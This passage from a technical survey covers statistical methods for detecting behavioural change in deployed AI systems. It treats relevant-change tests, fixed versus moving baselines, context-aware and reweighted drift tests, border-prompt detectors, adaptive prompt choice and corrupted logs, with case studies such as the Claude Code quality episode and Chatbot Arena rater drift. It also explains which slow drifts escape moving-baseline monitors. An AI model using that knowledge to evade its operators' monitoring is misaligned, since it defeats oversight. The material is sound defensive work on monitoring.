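$$\mathcal D(u) = \sup_f\,\sup_{v\le u}\left|\int_0^v m_f(w)\,dw - \frac vu\int_0^u m_f(w)\,dw\right|,$$

which is zero until some $m_f$ begins to move. With $f(x) = x$ the method detects changes in the mean, and with products of observations it detects changes in variance or autocorrelation. In principle, a family of cosines at many frequencies would cover the whole marginal distribution, as random Fourier features do for a kernel.

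Gradual changes are harder to date than jumps. After a jump, $\mathcal D(u)$ grows in proportion to the elapsed time, but after the start of a linear trend it grows in proportion to its square. The estimate of $\mathcal D(u)$ has a random error of order $1/\sqrt T$. If we ignore constants, when $T = 10{,}000$ a jump of one standard deviation stands out after about 100 observations, while a linear trend that would add up to one standard deviation over the whole record stands out after about 1,000.

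*On the Weak Convergence of the Function-Indexed Sequential Empirical Process* (2024) supplies part of the large-sample theory for detecting distributional change in finished records, without assuming stationarity. The theory applies to tests that compare the observations before and after each candidate change date using the Kolmogorov distance, as in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, or a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The null hypothesis is still that the marginal distribution never changes, but other properties of the stream may change under it.

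### Alarms only for changes that matter

An operator may accept small changes of any kind. Tests for relevant change replace "no difference" with "no difference larger than $\Delta$", where $\Delta$ is a tolerance chosen in advance. Bastian, Kutta and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes*, do this online for the mean. Their null hypothesis is

$$|\mu_n - \mu_1| \le \Delta \quad\text{for every } n,$$

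where $\mu_1$ is the mean during the reference period. The mean may jump any number of times within that band.

The monitor looks for jumps of any size by comparing neighbouring windows of many lengths. It then averages the observations since the last jump it found, at observation $\hat k$, and computes

$$\hat\Gamma_k = \frac{\sqrt N\,(k-\hat k)}{k}\Big(|\hat\mu_{\text{reference}} - \hat\mu_{\text{recent}}| - \Delta\Big),$$

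where $N$ is the size of the reference sample and $k$ counts all observations so far. The threshold allows for autocorrelation through an estimate of the long-run variance. It also has to allow for the future, because the chance of a false alarm depends on jumps that have not yet happened. Bastian and colleagues assume the worst case for the time ahead and relax the threshold as the monitor detects further jumps.

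A test of the new monitor used 50 hours of blood glucose readings from a volunteer with type 1 diabetes, whose insulin pump adjusted doses automatically. Four standard monitors, calibrated on a quiet night, all raised alarms before any reading left the range of 4 to 12 millimoles per litre. With a tolerance of 4, the new monitor raised none.

If nobody can set a tolerance in advance, the method can report at each step the largest tolerance $\Delta$ that it would reject. This needs no correction for trying many tolerances, because a mean within a narrow band is also within every wider one. An operator could plot this value on a dashboard as a conservative estimate of the stream's current distance from its reference.

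The size of the reference sample limits what such a test can establish. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 standard deviations, the mean has shifted by 0.6 and stayed there, and autocorrelation inflates the variance of averages by a factor of 9. If the reference sample is one day of 1,440 observations, its average has a standard error of 0.079, so the excess of 0.1 never exceeds 1.3 standard errors, however long monitoring continues. With ten reference days, the excess reaches two standard errors after about 4,800 new observations.

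Other versions define the tolerated movement differently. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) lets the mean of a finished record vary smoothly, and its null hypothesis is that the mean never moves more than a set distance from its initial level. *Change point analysis in non-stationary processes* (2018) instead limits the share of time the mean spends more than a set distance from normal, which would suit an operator who accepts brief excursions. Heinrichs and Dette (2020), in *A distribution free test for changes in the trend function*, test the trend of a locally stationary record. As the record grows, the probability of an alarm in a test with a nominal level of 5% tends to 0% when the departure is below the tolerance, to 5% when it equals the tolerance, and to 100% when it is above.

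### A tolerance for whole distributions

For a record of refusals coded as 0 or 1, the mean determines the whole marginal distribution, so a tolerance on the mean is enough. Bastian and colleagues' theorem holds only approximately for such a record, because it assumes noise of constant variance and the variance here depends on the refusal rate. For other measurements, the natural null hypothesis limits the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), $\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) \le \Delta$. The closest theory is in *Unified theory of testing relevant hypotheses in functional time series* (2025), where each observation is a curve and the null hypothesis limits the squared size of a jump in the mean curve. The squared MMD has the same form, because it is the squared distance between two mean embeddings. But the theory covers finished records, and extending it to a kernel's feature space would require a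 separate proof.

With a positive tolerance, the threshold is simpler than in an ordinary MMD test. Let $w$ be the kernel witness function from the betting tests, an observation's average similarity to $Q$ minus that to $P$. When $P$ and $Q$ differ, the error of the estimated squared MMD is approximately normal for large samples, with standard error

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_P\,\mathrm{Var}\,w(X)}{m} + \frac{\kappa_Q\,\mathrm{Var}\,w(Y)}{n}},$$

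where $\kappa_P$ and $\kappa_Q$ are the variance inflation factors of $w$ in the two samples of sizes $m$ and $n$. A one-time test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds $\Delta$ by 1.645 standard errors. Repeating the test after every observation would need a higher threshold.

The tolerance determines how much of each kind of change the operator accepts. For a standard normal score and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, a mean shift of half a standard deviation and a 62% increase in the standard deviation both give a squared MMD of 0.047. An operator who would accept the shift but not the wider spread needs a narrower kernel or separate tolerances.

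*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) also compares the MMD with a stated tolerance, but reverses the hypotheses: the null hypothesis is that the difference is large, and the test rejects it when the estimate is small enough. Such a test is useful before an operator adopts a new reference sample, because failing to find a difference in a small sample is not evidence that the samples agree.

### The cost of a moving baseline

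Many dashboards handle drift by letting the baseline follow the stream. An exponentially weighted baseline with factor 0.99 is

$$B_t = 0.99\,B_{t-1} + 0.01\,X_t.$$

An observation $j$ steps old has weight $0.01\times0.99^j$, so the weighted average age is $0.99/0.01 = 99$ steps. On a linear trend, the baseline therefore lags the current level by 99 times the slope.

Suppose the mean drifts upward by 0.005 standard deviations per step, and an alarm sounds when the current mean is more than 0.5 standard deviations from the baseline. The baseline's lag levels off at $99\times0.005 = 0.495$ standard deviations, so without noise the alarm never sounds, even though the mean drifts 5 standard deviations in 1,000 steps. The table repeats the calculation for a shorter and a longer memory.

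| Factor | Lag, in steps of the trend | Fastest drift that stays within the limit | That drift over 1,000 steps | Time a jump of 1 stays outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.056 per step | 56 | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.00505 per step | 5.05 | 68 steps |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.0005 per step | 0.5 | 692 steps |

A longer memory helps, but it also makes the baseline slower to follow legitimate changes. Adaptive forgetting, as in Jiang and Bodenham's detector, adjusts the memory length as data arrive, but the old behaviour still fades from the baseline.

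A fixed reference sample should be kept as well. Comparing recent data with the moving baseline detects jumps, while comparing them with the fixed sample detects accumulated drift, which in the example passes 0.5 after 100 steps. The fixed comparison needs a tolerance, or it will raise alarms for every harmless trend. It should also use data from the same phase of any cycle. Running both comparisons roughly doubles the false alarms unless each has a higher threshold.

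When the fixed comparison raises an alarm, somebody has to decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable. If it is, the operator can adopt a new reference sample but should keep the original, because a series of renewals acts as a moving baseline. Ten renewals that each accept a shift of 0.5 standard deviations in the same direction add up to a shift of 5 standard deviations.

### Agents that learn

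*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares fixed and moving baselines on agents that are supposed to change. Five agents, built on GPT-4o mini with a searchable memory, questioned each other about 50 facts. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so an agent had to keep learning to stay accurate. Agents that never revised what they had stored fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten.

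The chart embeds the agents' answers, summarises the whole group as one number per step, and raises an alarm when that number is too many standard deviations from its reference mean. When the limits were fixed from steps 100 to 300, ordinary learning soon moved the number outside them, and the chart kept raising alarms. Recomputing the limits from the latest 200 steps kept the number mostly within them.

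Helm and colleagues prove that a chart with a moving window of $w$ steps has only $w$ steps to detect a lasting jump. After that, the window contains only new behaviour, and the chance of an alarm returns to its normal level. The proof assumes independent observations, and they acknowledge that their own simulations violate this assumption. They also find that adaptive charts can miss departures that are slow enough, and they conjecture that every monitor faces some trade-off between accepting legitimate learning and detecting harmful drift.

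Comparing a stream with a fixed reference does not show whether a change comes from learning or a fault, but the choice of measurement can help. In the same simulations, agents that updated their memories stayed almost perfectly accurate on the 40 questions whose answers never changed. Learning should not lower that accuracy, so an operator could compare it with a fixed reference while letting the baseline for the other ten questions move.

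### Three changes that looked like one decline

For about six weeks in March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained that it had got worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms varied widely depending on when people used it and which features they relied on. Anthropic's post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the symptoms to three separate changes in the product. The changes did not affect the programming interface that other developers use.

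| In effect | Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Users of two models who kept the default |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted earlier reasoning on every turn, instead of once | Sessions on the same two models that had been idle for over an hour |
| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to keep answers short | Three models |

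Each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic reports that the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and that neither internal use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop from the instruction about length.

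Each of these was an abrupt change within its own slice of traffic. Normal traffic dilutes a fault's squared MMD just as old data in a window do, so if a fault affects 5% of requests, a kernel detector on the whole log would need about 400 times as many observations as one on the slice alone. The slice's detector would raise an alarm about 20 times sooner, even though it receives only a twentieth of the traffic. However, slicing creates more streams to watch, each with its own false alarms. Changes in the mix of requests can also shift the overall distribution while every slice stays the same.

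A moving baseline would have handled the episode badly. With a two-week window, the lower reasoning effort would have become the norm by 18 March, and the return to high effort on 7 April would have looked like the anomaly.

Ordinary log fields probably showed the changes more clearly than the complaints did. Lower effort uses fewer tokens, the bug caused requests to miss the cache, and the instruction shortened answers. An alarm on any of these would have shown when the change happened and which slice of traffic it affected, but not whether quality had dropped, since two of the three effects were intended. The release dates were known, and testing for a change at one known date needs a lower threshold than searching all dates, so the most sensitive check would have been to compare each affected slice before and after every release.

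### When the raters change

A stream can change because the measurement changes, even when the system stays the same. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The votes were cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. "Both are bad" made up 17.1% of these votes overall, and its share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that voters had judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

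There is strong evidence that the raters changed. The rise persisted when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, content and difficulty of prompts, and when they compared votes only within periods when the website did not change. The same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and voters who arrived later were harsher on their first vote. In 2024, voters who chose an answer preferred the stronger model as often as before. However, the study identifies voters only by network address and had no prompt texts, so it cannot rule out every change in what people asked.

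A monitor with a fixed reference and a tolerance of three points would have reported a decline in an unchanged model within two months. The raters' drift was not visible in the figures for the whole site, because the effects of much better models and harsher raters nearly cancelled out over the whole period. Across all votes, the monthly share ranged from 13.8% to 20.6%, but it was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

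The remedy is to have the same raters judge a frozen system at the same time. Chen and colleagues examined 18 unchanged models, 17 of which appeared to be getting significantly worse. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that excluded it, then subtracted that drift. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, although three models still showed a significant rise.

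Subtraction corrects a rate but not a whole distribution, so for numerical scores an operator could convert each new score to its percentile among the frozen system's current scores and test whether the distribution of these percentiles has changed. The percentiles stay the same if the raters' scale shifts without changing the order of scores. The frozen system needs enough ratings of its own, because its sampling noise affects every comparison. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the unadjusted rate as well. If users' needs have really grown, an unchanged model satisfies them less than it used to.

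## Inputs that are varied on purpose

The requests that reach an AI system also change, because users change or because the operator sends test prompts. These changes can shift the distribution of responses even when the system stays the same. To account for this, an operator can compare only responses to similar inputs, or choose the inputs directly.

### Separating the system from the mix of requests

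Let $\pi(x)$ be the share of requests of type $x$, and let $K(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the system gives output $y$ to such a request. The distribution of outputs is

$$P(y)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,K(y\mid x).$$

A monitor that records only outputs cannot tell a change in $\pi$ from a change in $K$.

Suppose a system refuses 1% of ordinary requests and 40% of sensitive ones. If 10% of traffic is sensitive, it refuses $0.9\times1\%+0.1\times40\%=4.9\%$ of all requests. If the sensitive share rises to 20%, it refuses 8.8%, although the system has not changed. A CUSUM designed for this rise, with an average run length (ARL) of 10,080, would raise an alarm after about 690 requests.

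A shift in the mix can also hide a real change. Suppose the sensitive share doubles as before, while an update lowers the refusal rate on sensitive requests from 40% to 20.5%. The overall rate is then $0.8\times1\%+0.2\times20.5\%=4.9\%$, unchanged. If requests arrive independently, the record of refusals has the same distribution as before, so no choice of kernel or lag can reveal the update.

The same cancellation can happen in a kernel's feature space. If $\mu_x$ is the mean embedding of the outputs for type $x$, and primes mark the new values, the overall mean embedding moves by

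$$\mu'-\mu=\sum_x\big(\pi'(x)-\pi(x)\big)\mu_x+\sum_x\pi'(x)\big(\mu'_x-\mu_x\big).$$

The first sum comes from the mix and the second from the system. In the example, they contribute +3.9 and −3.9 percentage points to the refusal rate.

When inputs come in a few known types, the operator can run a separate chart for each. A chart of sensitive requests alone would detect the update after about 106 of them, or 530 requests in total. But most prompts don't fall into a few clear types, so the operator needs a way to compare responses to inputs that are similar but not identical.

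### Comparing responses in similar contexts

Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, let the operator name a context $C$ whose distribution may change freely, such as the time of day, the topic or an embedding of the prompt. Their null hypothesis is that the monitored quantity $S$ has the same distribution as before given the context:

$$P_{\text{reference}}(S\mid C=c)=P_{\text{recent}}(S\mid C=c)$$

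for the contexts $c$ that occur in recent data. They measure departures by the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two conditional distributions, averaged over recent contexts.

To estimate it, they set aside some of the recent contexts, for example a quarter of them. For each one, a kernel regression gives a weighted average of the feature vectors in each sample, with most of the weight on observations from similar contexts. The squared distance between the two averages is the conditional MMD at that context.

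An ordinary permutation test would give the wrong threshold because shuffling also changes the mix of contexts in each sample. In the refusal example, with equally large samples, both shuffled samples would contain about 15% sensitive requests, rather than 10% and 20%. Cobb and Van Looveren instead fit a classifier that estimates the propensity score $e(c)$, the probability that an observation with context $c$ belongs to the recent sample. In the example, it is 67% for a sensitive request and 47% for an ordinary one. They then assign each observation to the recent sample with this probability, so each artificial recent sample again contains about 20% sensitive requests.

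The method requires overlap, meaning that every context in the recent data must also be possible in the reference data. The reference data can include other contexts too, so a batch from one night can be compared with a reference sample that covers day and night. But if users start writing in a language absent from the reference sample, their requests can't be compared with anything. Estimates are also less precise when the reference sample has few examples of a context. If 2% of 1,000 reference requests are sensitive, their estimated refusal rate of 40% is based on 20 requests and has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

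In simulations where only the range of contexts narrowed, ordinary two-sample tests raised far too many false alarms, while the context-aware test's false alarm rate stayed close to the nominal level. The context-aware test also had more power than a test on a subsample of the reference data chosen to match the recent contexts. In an experiment on photographs, with a classifier's prediction as the context, it had more power than an ordinary MMD test when one or two of six categories had changed, and about the same power when three or more had.

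The choice of context determines which changes the test can find. If the context includes earlier turns of a conversation and an update makes those turns worse, the test treats part of the damage as a permitted change of context. If the context is too coarse, a shift from mildly to severely sensitive requests still looks like a change in the system.

*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves that no valid conditional two-sample test has useful power without further assumptions. When contexts are continuous, the same context almost never occurs twice, so a test must assume that similar contexts lead to similar responses.

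The context-aware test also assumes that observations are independent given their contexts, and it compares two finished batches. In *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) warn against repeating a batch test on overlapping windows with its original threshold. In their experiments, this produced false-alarm rates orders of magnitude below the stated limit, which reduces the test's power and leaves the operator without a known ARL.

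### Betting with reweighted ranks

Conformal test martingales, which bet on the rank of each new score, raise alarms for any shift in the inputs. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, correct the ranks for expected shifts. If $v_i$ measures how unusual observation $i$ is, the weighted rank of observation $t$ is

$$p_t=\sum_i w_i\Big(\mathbf 1\{v_i>v_t\}+\theta_t\,\mathbf 1\{v_i=v_t\}\Big),$$

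where $\theta_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The sum covers the reference observations and the new one, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to how much more common the input $x_i$ has become. In the refusal example, a sensitive request gets a relative weight of 2 and an ordinary one 0.89.

If the weights are correct and the system responds to each input as before, the values $p_t$ are independent and uniform. The usual betting guarantees then hold for both a single martingale and the Shiryaev–Roberts version.

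The theorem also requires that, given the collection of past values, the next observation not depend on their order. The first versions of the paper omitted this condition, and Prinster and colleagues added it after finding a counterexample with only three observations. The condition holds for independent observations, but an autoregression violates it because the next value depends on which past value came last.

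WATCH runs two martingales. One monitors only the inputs, and the other monitors the relation between inputs and outcomes. When the first detects a shift, a classifier starts to learn the weights by separating old inputs from new ones, and the second martingale starts to use them. If only the second raises an alarm, WATCH attributes it to a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If both do, WATCH attributes the alarms to an input shift too extreme for the weights to correct. This diagnosis can be wrong when both kinds of change happen together, as in the example where more sensitive traffic hid an update.

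On medical survey data, a harmless shift in the inputs triggered an alarm from a standard conformal martingale but not from the weighted one. On photographs, light corruption of less than half the images triggered an alarm only from the standard version, while severe corruption of 70% of them triggered alarms from both.

Prinster and colleagues also changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three datasets. The table compares their method's average delays with those of an earlier method that monitors how often prediction intervals miss the true value.

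| Dataset | Weighted martingale, 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Earlier method, same limit | Weighted Shiryaev–Roberts, ARL 20,000 | Earlier method, same ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The advantage is large under the stricter limit. With a fixed ARL it is clear only for superconductors.

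These experiments needed the true outcome for every prediction, which deployed systems often lack. For a language model, the operator could use the prompt as the input and a score of the answer as the outcome, since both are available immediately. Estimating the weights for high-dimensional prompts is harder. The guarantee depends on the weights being correct, so an alarm can also mean that the classifier estimated them badly.

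### Fixed, randomised and paired prompts

An operator who sends test prompts controls the mix and doesn't have to estimate it. The three common designs differ in how they choose the prompts:

| Design | What it measures | Variation between prompts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: the same prompts every round | Change on those prompts | Cancels | Misses changes elsewhere; caches or targeted training can affect the answers |
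| Randomised: a fresh draw from a pool every round | Average change over the pool | Remains | Needs more prompts |
| Paired: a fresh draw, sent to both the current system and a frozen copy | Average difference over the pool | Mostly cancels | Needs a frozen copy and twice as many calls |

Suppose that differences between prompts account for 80% of a score's variance $\sigma^2$. With $n$ fresh prompts in each of two rounds, the difference between the average scores has variance $2\sigma^2/n$. Repeating the same $n$ prompts lowers this to $0.4\sigma^2/n$, so the operator needs a fifth as many prompts for the same precision. The result applies only to those prompts, and to generalise to the pool, the operator must add to this variance a term for how much the effect of the change varies between prompts.

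*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that sends the same fixed set of natural-language prompts to every model, so it needs no separate prompt search for a new or changed model. It accumulates the evidence with e-values.

If a judge model scores the answers, its drift can be corrected with a frozen copy, as with human raters. *Who Drifted* (2026) builds on another approach, which uses a small set of expensive labels to correct the judge's cheap scores.

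### Prompts on the border between two answers

Some prompts are far more sensitive to change than others. A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and the sampling temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly it favours the highest. If two tokens lead all others and their logits differ by $\delta$, the model picks the higher one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/\tau}}.$$

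Suppose the two most likely tokens have exactly equal logits and an update moves them apart by 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability of the token with the higher logit rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of samples to detect. At temperature 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, which a few samples would reveal. At that low temperature, a prompt with one clear favourite would give the same answer before and after the update.

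*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the top tokens are tied, the signal-to-noise ratio for small changes in almost every direction goes to infinity as the temperature approaches zero. Without a tie, the ratio instead goes to zero. Exact ties should be very rare in theory, but rounding and small irregularities in computation make them common enough to find.

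The B3IT detector sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose first output token varies. When two first tokens are equally likely, three samples include both 75% of the time. B3IT then collects 50 reference answers for each of five such prompts. Each later check collects three answers per prompt and compares the proportion of each answer with its proportion in the reference set.

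With so few samples, answers can all agree by chance. Suppose each prompt has two equally likely answers and all samples are independent. Three samples from one prompt then agree a quarter of the time. If an operator raised an alarm whenever all five prompts gave unanimous answers, an unchanged model would trigger a false alarm in about one of every 1,024 checks, or once every 43 days with hourly checks.

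Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on controlled changes to nine open-weight models. They measured accuracy as the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, and estimated the cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. B3IT reached an accuracy of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. The best competing method that also uses only output text, an MMD test, reached 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 for $67 a year. B3IT's accuracy was 0.87 even when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

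They also searched for border prompts on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and found them for 78% of the endpoints. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, but the trial covered only cheap endpoints.

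These results are strong evidence that border prompts save money, but weaker evidence about false alarms in practice. Most of the eight changes lack independent confirmation, and the rule that identified them required at least four days of stable behaviour before and after each change, so it couldn't have raised an immediate alarm. Server load can also affect the irregularities that break ties, so the proportions might shift while the model stays the same. An alarm does not indicate whether a change matters to users. Border prompts rarely carry over to another model, so the operator has to search again when the model is replaced. B3IT also fails if the provider hides the first tokens of the model's reasoning.

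### Testing a group of agents

Fixed prompts can also show whether a group of agents has changed. In *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bridgeford and Helm (2026) studied 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress. All used the same language model, but each could retrieve its own politician's tweets. For each of 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, Bridgeford and Helm limited the agents to tweets up to that date, asked every agent 100 questions on each of three topics, and collected 25 answers to each question.

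The method averages the embeddings of the answers to each question, computes the distance between every pair of agents and dates, and converts these distances into points in a few dimensions. The group statistic is the energy distance between the agents' points at two dates. To set the threshold, the method swaps each agent's two points with probability one half, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. Swapping within agents keeps the large, stable differences between agents from hiding a small shift that they share. In the harder simulations, this test had high power, while tests that ignored the pairing had almost none.

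The group test's false-alarm rate stayed close to the nominal 5% in simulations, whereas a test for individual agents had rates of 5% to 10%. Five agents are too few for the group test to detect a change at the 5% level. Swapping every agent leaves the energy distance unchanged, so five agents allow only 16 distinct arrangements and the p-value cannot fall below 6.25%.

Bridgeford and Helm chose two of the three topics as controls for the third, public health. They ranked the shifts between successive dates by size and compared the ranking with closeness to April 2021, the middle of the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic. The rank correlation was 0.51 for public health ($p=0.014$), 0.34 for general politics ($p=0.11$) and 0.01 for sweets and chocolate ($p=0.96$). The agents changed on all three topics, so without the controls a significant test result would have been little evidence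 of a link to the pandemic.

The swaps treat agents as independent, but politicians respond to the same news and to each other. A brief shared event can move all the agents in the same direction on one date, and the test will count this as a change no matter how many agents there are. The method also assumes that each agent's answers are independent of one another, so it does not suit agents that remember earlier questions.

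### Choosing the most informative input

Controlled sensing is the branch of change detection in which the operator chooses each input using the answers so far. Let $D_a$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the changed and normal responses to input $a$. Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, prove that the delay law then becomes

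$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\log(\mathrm{ARL})}{\max_a D_a}.$$

The best input is the one whose responses would differ most after the change. At an ARL of 10,000, raising the divergence per observation from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts the first-order delay from about 184 observations to 18. If the change affects the responses to only one of an operator's ten prompts, the operator could get this reduction by sending that prompt every time instead of rotating through all ten.

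The operator does not know in advance which change will occur. Veeravalli and colleagues assume a finite list of possible changes and proceed as follows:

1. Find the change on the list that best explains the last $w$ responses.
2. Send the input with the largest divergence for that change.
3. At a few scheduled times, send a random input instead.
4. Add the log-likelihood ratio of the response to a CUSUM, and raise an alarm when it reaches the threshold.

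The window keeps old, normal responses from dominating the estimate. The random inputs are needed because the favoured input may not distinguish the true change from the other changes on the list. As the ARL grows, the share of random inputs can shrink towards zero, and the procedure achieves the smallest possible detection delay to first order.

Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where to Look*, replace the search through the list with a bandit rule, a standard way to balance trying options against using the best one. The rule sends the input with the highest value of

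$$\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{4v\log W}{N_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the input's average log-likelihood ratio so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the operator has sent it, and $v$ bounds the noise. The second term favours inputs that the operator has rarely tried. The counts restart every $W$ steps, because otherwise the rule would settle on an input before the change and be slow to try others.

In their simulations, the mean rose by 1 in one of ten streams and by 0.1 in two others. For normal data, the divergences are 0.5 and 0.005. At an ARL of 10,000, an operator who observed only one of the weak streams would need about 1,840 observations to detect the change, a hundred times as many as with the strong one. The bandit rule had shorter delays than sampling the streams in turn, a greedy rule that stays with one stream until its evidence of a change runs out, and the procedure of Veeravalli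 and colleagues.

The optimality theorem is less informative at ordinary ARLs because it requires $W$ to be much smaller than $\log(\mathrm{ARL})$. Here $\log(\mathrm{ARL})$ is only 9.2, and Huang and colleagues' setting gives $W=18$. The rule tries all ten inputs after each restart, so more than half of the observations go to these trials, and the actual delay should be well above 18.

Inputs can also differ in cost. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) combines an accurate, expensive measurement with a cheap one. In AI monitoring, these might be a human rating and an automatic score. The chart starts with the expensive measurement and switches to the cheap one when the evidence for a change falls below zero. It switches back when the evidence recovers or after a set number of cheap measurements. The operator can choose any share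 of expensive measurements before a change, and the detection delay stays within a constant of the delay from always using the expensive measurement. This holds only if both measurements respond to the change.

Sending several inputs at once creates a search problem, because 1,000 prompts contain far too many sets of 20 to evaluate them all. *FAST* (2026) adds inputs one at a time, choosing each for its estimated information plus an allowance for uncertainty, which takes about 20,000 evaluations in this example. *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing* (2026) treats the choice of which test prompts and environments to build as a separate decision, since the operator pays for them even if they are rarely useful.

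### When the kind of change is unknown

Concentrating on the inputs that best reveal expected changes makes other changes harder to find. Suppose ten prompts are available and a change affects only one of them, with a divergence of 0.5. The table gives the first-order delay at an ARL of 10,000 for a chart designed with the affected prompt known.

| Share of observations on the favoured prompt | Delay if the change affects that prompt | Delay if it affects one of the other nine |
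|---|---|---|
| 10% (equal shares) | 184 | 184 |
| 50% | 37 | 332 |
| 90% | 20 | 1,658 |
| 100% | 18 | never detected |

Because the affected prompt is unknown, each prompt needs its own chart, which raises the threshold by $\log 10$ and adds about 25% to these delays. Dividing the budget equally among the prompts minimizes the worst-case delay. A sensible compromise is to spend part of the budget on prompts that target known risks and the rest on a broad random sample.

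The problem is harder when the distributions are unknown, because the operator can't compute the divergences. Huang and colleagues estimate the evidence for a change in the mean separately for each stream. On bounded data, this detected changes with much shorter delays than sampling the streams in turn, but they have no theorem for it, and it tests only for changes in the mean. A kernel version would need many observations to learn which inputs show a large MMD.

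Choosing inputs adaptively may also bring little benefit. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that uniform sampling can be competitive with active selection for estimating a model's average accuracy on a fixed benchmark. That estimate requires information about every kind of question, as does searching for an unknown change.

### What adaptive choice does to thresholds

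When earlier answers determine the next prompt, the responses are not independent, even if the system treats every prompt separately. Suppose an operator follows each refusal with a sensitive prompt and every other answer with an ordinary one. With the original refusal rates, a refusal follows another 40% of the time and follows a normal answer 1% of the time. The operator's rule therefore gives the log an overall refusal rate of 1.6% and a correlation of 0.39 between neighbouring responses, which inflates the variance of averages over many responses by a factor of 2.3. A threshold set from randomly chosen prompts would be based on the wrong refusal rate and the wrong correlation.

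The likelihood-ratio chart avoids the problem by comparing each response with the normal responses to the same input. Because the operator chooses the input before seeing the response, the ratio has mean one given the past, whatever rule the operator uses. Veeravalli and colleagues use this to prove that the usual CUSUM threshold, the logarithm of the target ARL, remains valid under any adaptive rule. The proof requires the response to depend only on the current input, so the operator should send each prompt in a new session and bypass caches. It also requires knowing the exact distribution of normal responses to every input.

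Choosing prompts adaptively magnifies errors in the estimates of their normal rates. Suppose 100 prompts each have a true refusal rate of 50%, and the operator estimates each rate from 20 reference answers. On average, about one prompt will have an estimate as extreme as 20% or 80% by chance. An adaptive rule will select that prompt because it appears to have changed the most. If the chart uses 20% as the normal rate and 50% as the changed rate, each answer adds 0.22 units of evidence on average, and the chart reaches the threshold for an ARL of 10,000 after about 41 answers, even though the refusal rate has not changed. Collecting fresh reference answers for a prompt before relying on it removes this selection effect, although the new estimate will still have some error.

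Human testers looking for failures often choose inputs without an explicit rule. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that standard theory for active testing requires a sampling scheme specified in advance, and develops a framework that lets testers choose both subgroups and prompts as they go.

If a frozen copy of the system is available, pairing it with the current system solves much of the problem without a model of normal behaviour. The operator sends each chosen prompt to both systems and bets on the difference $g(Y_t)-g(Y'_t)$, where $Y_t$ is the current system's answer, $Y'_t$ is the frozen copy's, and $g$ is a bounded score fixed before either answer arrives. If the two systems have the same response distribution for every prompt, whatever came before, this difference has mean zero given the past. The bet is therefore fair under any rule for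 choosing prompts, so the usual ARL guarantee for betting applies.

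## Detection when some observations are corrupted

Controlling the inputs carefully does not help if the log records the answers incorrectly. A timeout may appear as an empty answer, a retry may create duplicate entries, a judge model may return a default score, or someone may plant false entries.

### Huber contamination

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the standard model of such errors in 1964. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of the observations comes from an arbitrary distribution instead of the one under study. Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, let that distribution differ at every time step:

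$$X_t \sim (1-\varepsilon_t)F_t + \varepsilon_t H_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \le \varepsilon < \tfrac12.$$

Here $F_t$ describes what the system really does and $H_t$ describes the corrupted entries. The operator wants an alarm when $F_t$ changes, whatever happens to $H_t$.

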